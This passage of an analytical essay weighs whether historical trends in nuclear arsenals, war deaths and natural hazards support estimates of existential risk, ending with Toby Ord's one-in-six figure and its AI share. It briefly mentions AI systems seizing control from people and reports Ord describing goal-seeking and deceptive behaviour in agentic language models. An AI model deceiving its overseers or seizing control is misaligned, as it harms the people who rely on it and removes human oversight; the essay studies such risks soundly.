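Governments gave up warheads but kept the knowledge and industry needed to make more, so the fall does not show that people have become much less able to destroy. The decline may also be ending. Warhead numbers fell because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads faster than they and others deployed new ones, and SIPRI expects that to reverse in the coming years. The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026, and China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other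 country. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, find that the number of warheads available for use has already risen by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on high alert.

The danger from a nuclear arsenal also depends on how likely a nuclear war is, which may rise while the number of warheads falls. A smaller arsenal can still be large enough to cause a global disaster. Past some point, adding or removing warheads has little effect on how much harm a war would do.

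### Did war become less deadly?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run, including war since 1945. He mainly measures deaths relative to population. In *The World Is Not Falling Apart* (2014), Pinker and the conflict researcher Andrew Mack estimated that wars killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world each year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, in the low teens during the Vietnam War, and fewer than one in the early twenty-first century. The rate has since risen. Wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine killed more than 200,000 people in 2022, or about 2.5 per 100,000.

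The Second World War killed about 55 million people, more than any other war. But when Pinker scaled the death tolls of earlier wars and massacres up to the world population of the mid-twentieth century, the Second World War ranked ninth. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China ranked first, with 36 million deaths, equivalent to 429 million. The 36 million figure comes from a fall in the number of people recorded in Chinese censuses, and many historians think much of that fall reflects a breakdown in record-keeping, which makes the ranking less reliable.

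Roland, a military historian, reports that war casualties fell by 82% between 1950 and 1995, and credits nuclear weapons as the first weapons their owners did not dare to use. The Korean War began in 1950, so the drop looks larger than it would from a quieter starting year. If Roland's explanation is right, nuclear weapons reduced deaths in most years but created some chance of a war far worse than any before it. A graph of annual deaths would not show that risk unless such a war happened.

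Critics of Pinker make a statistical objection based on heavy tails. A quantity has a heavy tail if rare, extremely large values account for most of the total. War deaths have a heavy tail, whereas adult height does not, because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

Suppose that 100 wars each kill at least 10,000 people, and that every hundredfold increase in size makes wars ten times rarer. Then about 32 of the 100 wars kill at least 100,000 people, ten kill at least a million, three kill at least ten million and one kills 100 million. The typical war kills about 40,000, but the average is about 1.6 million, because a few very large wars account for most of the deaths. Without the largest war, the average falls to about 640,000. Suppose instead that the tail is thin, so that every additional 100,000 deaths halves the number of wars. Then only about one war in a thousand would reach a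 million deaths, and a war on the scale of either world war would practically never happen.

With a heavy tail, a long quiet period is weak evidence of change. Suppose that one of these wars begins every four years and that each has about a 3.2% chance of killing ten million people or more. Even if that risk had not fallen since 1945, the chance that none of the 20 wars in the following 80 years would kill that many is 0.968^20, or about 52%.

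Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb applied this reasoning to 565 conflicts over two thousand years in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). To allow for errors in old death tolls, they varied the figures and checked whether the results held. They also limited the deaths possible in their model to the world's population. They estimated that the true average number of deaths per conflict is at least three times the average in the record, because the record is too short to include a representative number of the very worst conflicts. Conflicts that killed ten million people or more came over a century apart on average, so seven decades without one could not establish a trend.

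In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined how long a peace must last to count as a trend. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data set, which counts battle deaths. He called the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, large wars. Nineteen of these began in the 117 years to 1939, and only five in the 64 years after that. Clauset then simulated many histories in which wars began about as often as they really did and the size of each was drawn at random from the same distribution throughout. Both the violence of 1914 to 1939 and the calm that followed were fairly common in these simulations. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

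Clauset's test would probably miss a real but moderate improvement, so a count of large wars can't settle whether the world is as dangerous as before. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used the same data in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), but modelled wars of all sizes and looked for the date when the distribution most likely changed. They found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars around 1950. Pinker had discussed heavy tails in his book, and replied to Taleb that he was describing a past decline without promising that it would last.

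The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought the world's death rate from war was the wrong measure, because it falls when the population grows in countries far from any war, even if states are as ready to fight as ever. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he separated how often states start conflicts from how far wars escalate. To measure the first, he compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought each other. If anything, this rate rose in the nineteenth century and during the Cold War, and it fell only after the Cold War ended. To measure escalation, he compared battle deaths with the populations of the countries at war, and found no downward trend. He concluded that if the tendency to escalate stayed the same, a war deadlier than either world war was quite likely within his readers' lifetimes.

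Escalation matters most for the argument about catastrophe because the worst outcomes come from the few wars that keep growing. Clauset's fitted distribution implies that a war that has passed a given death toll has about a 30% chance of reaching ten times that toll. He also used it to estimate a median wait of roughly 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, which at a constant rate is about a 5% chance per century. This estimate deserves little trust because it extends the curve to a war about 60 times as deadly as the Second World War. Even a billion deaths would be an ordinary catastrophe in this terminology if the survivors could recover.

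None of these authors found that deaths in war rose along with the power of weapons. Some see a decline since 1945, while others see no reliable trend. Neither view settles whether existential risk grew.

### What one person or a small group could do

Everything so far concerns armies and states. Building tens of thousands of warheads took the resources of a superpower, and a small number of governments could agree to reduce them. A rise in the harm that one person or a small group can do would be harder to reverse.

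This is the trend in Nielsen's curve of harm. The curve is still low today. His example is Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, an atrocity that led to changes in law and policing but did not threaten humanity. Nielsen draws a horizontal line at the level where a small group could endanger everyone, and asks whether the curve will ever reach it. It would if someone discovered what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today, but Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover one eventually if science continues under present institutions.

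Nielsen's main reason is that people have failed to suspect enormous possibilities in nature before. In the early twentieth century, hardly anyone suspected that bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Understanding why it would work took decades of discoveries in physics. Nielsen concludes that our failure to imagine a recipe for ruin is weak evidence that none exists.

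This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that no recipe exists, but it does not show that one is likely. The atomic bomb shows that physics can hold very destructive surprises. For the argument to work, such a surprise must also be easy to exploit, and there is no precedent for that. The bomb was never cheap or simple, decades of further progress have not brought it within reach of small groups, and Nielsen himself says that it does not qualify as a recipe for ruin.

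The curve is a sketch, and the available data do not clearly show it rising. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack at the time. To find out whether this was a sign of a new era, Clauset and Ryan Woodard fitted heavy-tailed distributions to four decades of attacks in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013). They found that the chance of at least one event of that size in the period had been between 11% and 35%, so the attack can be explained without a change in what terrorists could do. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Nielsen believes that a similar group would have a much easier time today. Records of past deaths can't test that belief, because they depend on what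 attackers tried as well as what they could have done.

Nielsen acknowledges that much of the argument rests on intuition. He observes that people who expect recipes for ruin to turn up tend to worry more about existential risk than people who doubt it. He suspects that training explains part of the difference, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much remains undiscovered in the physical world that many economists lack, though economists understand scarcity better. He also gives three reasons why a detailed scenario can't easily settle the matter. Any route to disaster that people can describe today doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find, a convincing warning would lead people to close off the route, and those who can think of a plausible one have good reason to keep quiet. These reasons explain why the evidence is thin, but they are not a substitute for evidence.

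Whether something counts as a recipe for ruin also depends on the state of the world. A disease that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is immune. The order of discoveries matters too, because a weapon is less dangerous if a good defence exists when it appears. Nielsen worries most about what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. If one exists, the only protection may be to avoid the research that leads to it.

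Nielsen expects superintelligence to change the trend by speeding up science and technology as a whole. He says that if superintelligence were not coming soon, he would probably leave the problem to later generations, because people have handled the dangers of technology surprisingly well so far. His alarm therefore comes much more from the acceleration he expects than from the twentieth-century record.

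The acceleration may be smaller than Nielsen expects. Science depends on observations that sometimes take many years, and even a vast number of brilliant minds would have to wait for the results. Nielsen accepts this, but thinks that superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. If he is right and a recipe for ruin exists, AI would help someone find it sooner, leaving less time to prepare a defence. If no such recipe exists, destructive power could grow much faster than before and still level off below his line.

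## How much existential risk did the twentieth century carry?

The second premise of the argument from trends is that existential risk grew along with human power. Checking it means comparing the risk people faced before and after they became able to destroy themselves. Humanity's long survival gives a fairly firm upper bound on the earlier risk, but estimates of the later risk rest mostly on judgement.

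### Natural risk

For almost all of human history, the only threats to the whole species came from nature, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bounded the total risk from these threats using how long humans have already survived. That record reflects every natural hazard, including any not yet discovered, which a sum of the known hazards would leave out.

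If the natural hazard rate has a constant value μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion, so a rate that high is not credible. Lower rates are harder to exclude, and the ceiling depends on how strict a test one applies:

| Record of survival | How much less likely the record is at this rate than at a negligible one | Ceiling per year | Ceiling per century |
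|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | A million times | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Ten times | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Ten times | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The upper bound of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite is therefore less certain than it looks. It passes only the looser test, and it is based on the survival of a whole genus, even though several of its species died out.

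As a rough check, estimates for other mammals run from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest implies an annual risk of about one in 560,000, which is well below the first two ceilings but slightly above the lowest. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the earth about once every six million years. Supervolcanoes may erupt as often as every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord says the total natural risk can't be much higher than about one in 10,000 per century. That fits the evidence, though the true ceiling could be several times higher.

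This method puts no upper limit on the risks that people create, because it works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence about the risk from them. The method does give some information about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. If a natural disease now has more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold if the lowest upper limit is right.

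An exception is when the same events also occur in nature. Some people worried that particle accelerators might set off a disaster that destroys the planet. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least a thousand times as often. They used the age of the planet and its surroundings to derive an upper limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk from accelerators. Nuclear war and engineered diseases have no natural counterpart that would allow such a calculation.

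### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest way to turn a record without catastrophes into a forecast is a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before one looks at the record. After n years without a catastrophe, the rule gives

P(at least one catastrophe in the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

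The formula comes from averaging over all the possible values. The average chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), and the average chance of surviving n + m years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving m more years after the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of catastrophe in those m years is one minus this.

The estimated risk over the next hundred years is 100/182, or about 55%, if we count only the 81 years since 1945. It falls to 100/200,101, or about one in 2,000, if we count the whole history of the species.

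| Starting point | Years without an existential catastrophe | Chance for the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| First modern humans | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| First farming | 10,000 | 1% |
| First cities and writing | 5,000 | 2% |
| Industrial Revolution | 200 | 33% |
| First atomic bomb | 81 | 55% |

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) apply the rule to the last 10,000 years, which they call a naive application, and get at most around a 1% chance of natural extinction in the next century. Ord gets 50% from a similar calculation for the industrial period and concludes that such arguments give only a weak upper bound on the risk from modern technology.

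The gap between 0.05% and 55% comes almost entirely from the length of the record. The formula uses no facts about nuclear weapons, and it would give the same 55% for an alien invasion, which has not happened since 1945 either. With so few years of data, the starting assumption largely determines the result. The rule assumes at the start that a 90% annual chance of catastrophe is as plausible as a 1% chance, which nobody believes. If we assume instead that all values of the chance *per century* are equally plausible, the 55% falls to 36%. The same change makes no visible difference to the figure from 200,000 years, because a record that long outweighs the starting assumption.

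So 55% is not a serious estimate of the danger. The looser of the two tests for natural risk gives a better sense of what the years since 1945 can show. Applied to those years, it rules out only annual risks above about one in 35. An annual risk of one in 35 would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe over a century, so the record is compatible with nearly any level of risk that anyone has proposed.

### The chance of a nuclear war

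Because the survival record is so uninformative, most estimates for the nuclear age are made by multiplying the chance of a large nuclear war by the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% and the chance that it would end humanity's potential at about 2%, which gives one in 1,000. He had expected a higher figure before he researched the book.

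The largest survey on the first factor, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war within a hundred years at 20–50%. In an interview summarised in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, Gross suggested that annual figure, though he called it crude.

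To compare these figures, we can convert them to annual and hundred-year rates. The conversion assumes constant risk and treats the survey's period as twenty years.

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Per hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | At least ten million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.05% | 5% |
| Nuclear experts | At least ten million deaths | 0.26% | 23% |
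| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear war | 0.2–0.7% | 20–50% |
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 87% |

Some of the spread comes from definitions, since a "nuclear war" might involve two warheads or two thousand. But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question and differed by a factor of five. Differences of this size matter over long periods. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that an annual probability of 0.04% gives a one in 33 chance that nuclear weapons will be used by 2100, whereas 1% a year makes their use more likely than not.

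The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence against the highest estimate, Gross's 2% a year. If the risk had been that high throughout, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 19%. But Gross was describing present conditions, which include weaker arms control, a war in Europe and nine nuclear-armed states. The chance of avoiding nuclear war over the same period would have been 81% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters' rate, so we can't tell from the record which group is closer.

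### Close calls

Incidents that nearly led to nuclear war seem to offer more data on the risk than the absence of such a war does. The best known is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A former US airman says that during a false alarm the same year, a lieutenant refused to abort a missile launch and two men received orders to shoot him if he persisted. In 1979 a training programme made American computers falsely show a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist.

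To estimate the probability of war from a list of such incidents, researchers have to decide whether to count false alarms, accidents with weapons and political crises together, and how likely each one was to lead to war. If there were ten close calls, for example, the chance of at least one war was about 10% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and 65% if each had a 10% chance. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how close the incidents came to war. A false alarm that officers recognised within minutes may show that the warning system was dangerous, that the safeguards worked, or both. Secrecy also makes the estimate harder, because some incidents become public only decades later and on the word of one witness.

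Kennedy's odds are hard to check for the same reason. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war in the next hundred years at 5%, far below the odds Kennedy gave for a single crisis. Perhaps Kennedy was too pessimistic, or had a smaller war in mind, or the world has become much safer since. Governments did learn something from the Cuban crisis. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had found it so hard to communicate that they set up a direct line between their governments. According to the abstract for the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the experts and superforecasters surveyed thought a crisis communication system among several countries was the most promising way to reduce the risk.

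A high estimate can also change the risk it describes. In October 2022, US intelligence about a possible Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine alarmed President Joe Biden, who reportedly spoke of "Armageddon". The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that this fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that even a rise in the probability from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious, and that such concerns had made the US government more reluctant to send long-range weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this can't show whether the estimates were too high, because officials acted on them.

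### Could a nuclear war end humanity's prospects?

The second factor is harder to estimate than the first. As *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly everyone across all the environments people live in, and left the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The main concern in a nuclear war is nuclear winter, because the blasts alone would kill far too few people. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the earth for years, so that harvests fail far from the fighting.

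Carl Sagan thought that a nuclear winter could cause extinction. Ord found that the scientists who study it now don't suggest this and, when asked, don't see how it could happen. He gives the example of New Zealand, which might keep an industrial society going while much of the world starved, because it is an unlikely target, the sea would moderate its climate and its people could fish.

Ord still allows a 2% chance because the models may have left something out. Researchers first studied blast and fallout, and nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years after the first bomb, so they could have missed another effect of that size. Future governments might also build far larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. And civilisation could collapse and never recover. Ord has heard estimates of the chance of recovery ranging from 10% to 99.9%. He is somewhat reassured that civilisation arose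 independently more than five times, though Wiblin points out that there has been only one industrial revolution.

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, traces the effects of nuclear detonations through fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. It examines four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and finds major uncertainties and missing data at every stage. It recommends that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided on the question. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel that will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

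The estimate is the product of the probabilities of each step, so uncertainty about each one compounds. If five steps must all go badly and each has a probability between 30% and 60%, the probability that all five do is between 0.2% and 8%.

### One in a hundred

Ord puts the existential risk over the whole twentieth century at about one in a hundred, a figure B.V.E. Hyde repeats in a 2024 review for the Journal of Futures Studies. That is ten times the existential risk Ord gives for nuclear war over the next hundred years. He may think that nuclear war was a much greater danger during the Cold War than it will be in the coming century, or that other dangers made up part of the twentieth-century total.

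The existential risk from nuclear war would be one in a hundred if, for example, a large nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening and a 2% chance of causing permanent ruin, or if both chances were 10%. Multiplying Kennedy's odds of war in 1962 by Ord's 2% chance of ruin gives a risk of 0.7% to 1% for that year alone. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use an illustrative 0.1% chance that a nuclear war causes extinction, which with Kennedy's odds gives an extinction risk of only about 0.03% to 0.05%.

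With a 5% chance of war and a 0.1% chance that war would lead to ruin, the nuclear risk for the century would be one in 20,000, or 0.005%. This matches the lowest of the published estimates that 80,000 Hours cites, which range from 0.005% to 1% for the next hundred years. It is also below the lowest ceiling on natural risk, one in 8,700 per century. Someone who accepts figures like these can't be sure that human-made risk exceeded natural risk. Ord's estimate of one in a hundred implies a much larger change. If nearly all of that risk fell after 1945, the annual risk was about one in 5,500, roughly 160 times the natural ceiling converted to an annual rate.

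A total for the century also depends on how one treats dangers that turned out not to exist. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the heat might set off a reaction that would burn the oceans and kill all life above ground. They thought it unlikely but feared that their calculations had missed something. We now know that the chance was zero, but they went ahead with the test when their evidence had not ruled the reaction out. Estimates of existential risk usually include such dangers, because they describe how worried a reasonable person should have been at the time.

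Ord's estimate of a one in a hundred existential risk in the twentieth century is a defensible guess, but not a measurement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that his estimates for the coming century should "show the right order of magnitude". That caveat applies at least as much to his estimate for the past.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can observe a history in which humanity died out, however dangerous the past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argued that, because of it, the historical record understates the risk of events that could have ended human life. For events certain to kill everyone, they thought history should give us no confidence at all. If they are right, our survival since 1945 is even weaker evidence about risk than it seems, and the upper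 limits on natural risk may be too low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for this worry by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. When that step could happen early by luck, the largest correction in their simplest model less than doubled the ceilings. The correction is small because, if extinction typically happened within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science in time would have done so quickly and would look back on a past of about 1,000 years instead of 200,000. The correction becomes large only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to appear, which they found implausible.

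Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that even this correction is a mistake. He takes an example from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom in which a supervolcano has a one in two chance of erupting in each period, and people have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. People who are still alive after many periods will probably find that the volcano erupted in only about one period in 11. The true rate is 5.5 times that, so the survivors seem bound to underestimate it.

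This overlooks how unlikely such survivors are. Suppose that people find one eruption in 11 periods, and compare two explanations:

- If the chance of an eruption is 1/2, the probability of this exact history is 1/2 × 1/10 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.00005.
- If the chance is 1/11, the probability is 1/11 × 1/10 × (10/11)^10, or about 0.0035.

The history is 72 times as likely if eruptions are rare. The one in ten chance of survival appears in both products, so it cancels out. Survivors can estimate the rate from the eruptions they find, just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses.

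Thomas makes the same point with an observer on Mars, who could have watched humanity die out. She knows as much about the earth's eruptions as people on earth do, so she should reach the same estimate, even though only they needed luck to be alive. His argument assumes that we should reason from known chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Thomas defends this assumption but acknowledges that philosophers dispute it. The burden of proof now seems to lie with those who think survivors should ignore their own survival.

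For nuclear weapons, the dispute matters less than it might appear, because survivorship can hide only the wars that leave no survivors. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war over some period was 50%, and that only 2% of nuclear wars would end humanity. People living after that period would still have a 49.5% chance of finding a nuclear war in their history, so survivorship can't explain why we find none.

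### From one century to a trend

Even if our survival counts as ordinary evidence, it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Someone who put the twentieth century's risk at one in 100 would have given humanity a 99% chance of surviving it, and someone who put it at one in 10,000 would have said 99.99%. Survival therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01. Even compared with an estimate of one in two, it favours the one in 10,000 estimate by a factor of only about two.

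A century without an existential catastrophe is compatible with a risk that rose, fell or stayed level. The case for a rise rests on comparing the upper bound on natural risk with judgements about nuclear war. It supports at most one increase, around 1945, of very uncertain size, and that is too little to extrapolate from. Ord's figures don't show a steady rise either. If nuclear weapons account for most of his one-in-a-hundred estimate for the twentieth century, he expects them to pose less risk over the next hundred years than they did then. His much higher estimate for the present century must then come mainly from technologies whose risks were not tested in the twentieth.

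## How do people get from these trends to a number for AI?

Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next hundred years is the best-known number in this debate. He describes it in terms of three levels of risk. Natural hazards carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a century. Ord judges the existing human-made risks to be about 30 times larger, or 0.3%, and the emerging ones about 50 times larger again, or 15%. The three add up to 15.3%, or roughly one in six.

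### What each rung rests on

*The Precipice* estimates the risk from each danger separately. The factors of 30 and 50 only summarise the results, though they can make the estimate look like an extrapolation in which each kind of danger multiplies the risk from the one before it.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Data on how long humans and other species have survived |
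| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, informed by history and climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, informed by climate models |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement, informed by a record of laboratory leaks |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Judgement, with some element of trend |

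Only the first row rests mainly on data, and the last row comes closest to using a trend. Ord told Lofthouse (2020, *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*) that people keep discovering risks they knew nothing about a couple of decades earlier. Expecting more such discoveries is a modest and reasonable extrapolation, but it doesn't show whether the risk is one in 30 or one in 3,000.

The existing dangers add up to 0.3%, less than a third of the 1% that Ord gives for the twentieth century. By his figures, the next hundred years would be safer than the last hundred if people stopped inventing dangerous things. The whole increase comes from the last four rows. If the dangers are independent, all eight rows together give 17.8%, or 8.7% without AI. AI therefore accounts for about half of the total, and a reader who rejects only Ord's figure for AI would still expect a far more dangerous century than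 the twentieth.

### One in ten for AI

Ord's figure for AI amounts to a one in two chance that people will develop AI systems this century that can outperform them in every area, multiplied by a one in five chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. The first factor reflects what AI researchers expected when he wrote the book, and the second is his view of how hard it would be to keep control of such systems. Neither comes from the history of weapons or economic growth.

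Ord adds that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range from one in 30 to three in ten. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject. A commenter on the post suggests that the factor of three comes from rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can change an estimate by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. If so, the range leaves little room for any other error.

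It is also unclear which risks Ord's one in ten covers. He mostly discusses a system that seizes control from people, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power, and the post could not establish whether he had counted them. This matters because the argument from trends is about people gaining power and using it badly, so the twentieth-century record bears most directly on misuse, where an AI system does exactly what a malicious or reckless owner wants. Someone alarmed by that record has reason to worry about misuse, but can't cite Ord's number as an estimate of that risk.

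In any list of rough guesses, the danger ranked highest has probably been overestimated. Suppose that five dangers each have a true risk of 0.1%, and that each guess is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. The chance that at least one guess comes out at 1% is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, and that danger will look like the obvious priority even though it is no worse than the rest. The bias shrinks if the forecaster has good reasons for the ranking. Ord gives reasons for putting AI first, but there are no past cases to check them against, so nobody knows how large a correction to make.

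*Critical Review of The Precipice* explains why the size of these numbers matters even to people who would want to reduce the risks anyway. Ord's main thesis is that humanity is living through a short period of uniquely high, unsustainable risk. If the figures for AI and engineered pandemics are much too high, that thesis fails, though there may still be good reasons for caution.

### Ord's later view

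Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were heavily rounded and he thought none had changed much. He said that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

His reasons concern particular events and discoveries. Estimated climate risk fell partly because countries had avoided the worst path of emissions, and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. The narrower range showed that the world was already safer than people had feared. A curve of estimated risk mixes changes in the danger with changes in what people know about it, so it can fall or rise when the danger itself has stayed the same.

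Ord described how AI had changed since he wrote the book. The leading systems then were game-playing agents that learned to win by any available means and had no information about human values. The leading systems of 2024 were language models, which were not inherently agents and had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. The hard part was now to make those ideas guide what the models did. A less favorable change was that the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, which Ord thought would push laboratories into riskier decisions. He welcomed governments' new attention to AI.

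The first of these reassurances has since weakened, because companies now train language models to work as agents. By November 2025 Ord was describing goal-seeking and deceptive behaviour in them, according to the episode summary for Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still puts the overall chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century at roughly one in six.

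### What an extrapolation would need

Ord did not extrapolate, but we can ask what it would take to get from his 1% for the twentieth century to one in six by extending a trend. Probabilities don't add up neatly over time, so the comparison has to use cumulative risk, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of survival:

twentieth century: −ln(0.99) = 0.0101

next hundred years: −ln(5/6) = 0.182

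The second figure is 18 times the first. If the danger comes from invention, and each invention is as risky as it was in the twentieth century, the second figure requires 18 times as much invention in the next hundred years as in that century. World output doubled about every 23 years in the twentieth century. If invention keeps pace with output, an eighteenfold speed-up means that the economy doubles every 15 months for a hundred years. Even the optimistic economists expect far slower growth.

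The alternative is for the hazard rate to rise. Its average over the coming century would have to be 18 times the twentieth-century average, which is slightly more than four doublings. That sounds more attainable, since output itself went through almost four doublings between 1913 and 2000. The result depends on where the curve starts and how steeply it climbs. Suppose that the whole 1% fell between 1945 and 2000, and use the doubling times of world output, 23 years for most of the twentieth century and 19 years since 2000, as possible growth rates for the hazard:

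| Hazard rate, 1945 to 2000 | Hazard rate after 2000 | Probability of catastrophe, 2000 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1.8% |
| Doubles every 23 years | Constant | 3.7% |
| Constant | Doubles every 23 years | 11% |
| Constant | Doubles every 19 years | 17% |
| Doubles every 23 years | Doubles every 23 years | 21% |

So a forecaster can reach one in six from twentieth-century trends without mentioning AI. This is the best case for the argument, and it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the twentieth century's risk was 1%, which was a guess. If it was really 1 in 10,000, the same curve that gave 21% gives 0.24%. The second is that the hazard rate grows with the economy, but nuclear stockpiles, at least, have shrunk since the mid-1980s while output kept growing.

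AI contributed practically nothing to existential risk in the twentieth century, so it has no trend of its own to extend. Even a successful extrapolation would therefore give only a total for all dangers. To get a number for AI, the forecaster has to decide how much of that total to assign to it, and that decision depends on beliefs about AI that the extrapolation was supposed to make unnecessary.

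### Flint's ten thousand years

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint argues only that AI will raise existential risk by default, and he gives no number. His argument starts from the claim that every powerful system today has people among its working parts. A court needs judges and clerks, and even a search engine would soon stop working without engineers to maintain it. AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that contain no people.

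Flint thinks this matters because people are good at improving whatever they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and mobile phones, but have never been able to tinker with human minds. Once a powerful system has no human parts, its makers can improve all of it by trial and error. Human power would then grow quickly over years or decades, whether people later lost it to the machines or kept it for ever.

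Flint then observes that humans have become far more powerful over the past few millennia and that existential risk is much higher as a result. He describes the graph of risk against power over ten thousand years as "very much up-and-to-the-right", and infers that another quick gain in power should, by default, raise the risk again. He allows for exceptions, and compares humanity to a teenager who receives vast wealth and influence. Getting them suddenly would probably go badly, but a gradual gain might go well if the teenager grew wiser at the same pace.

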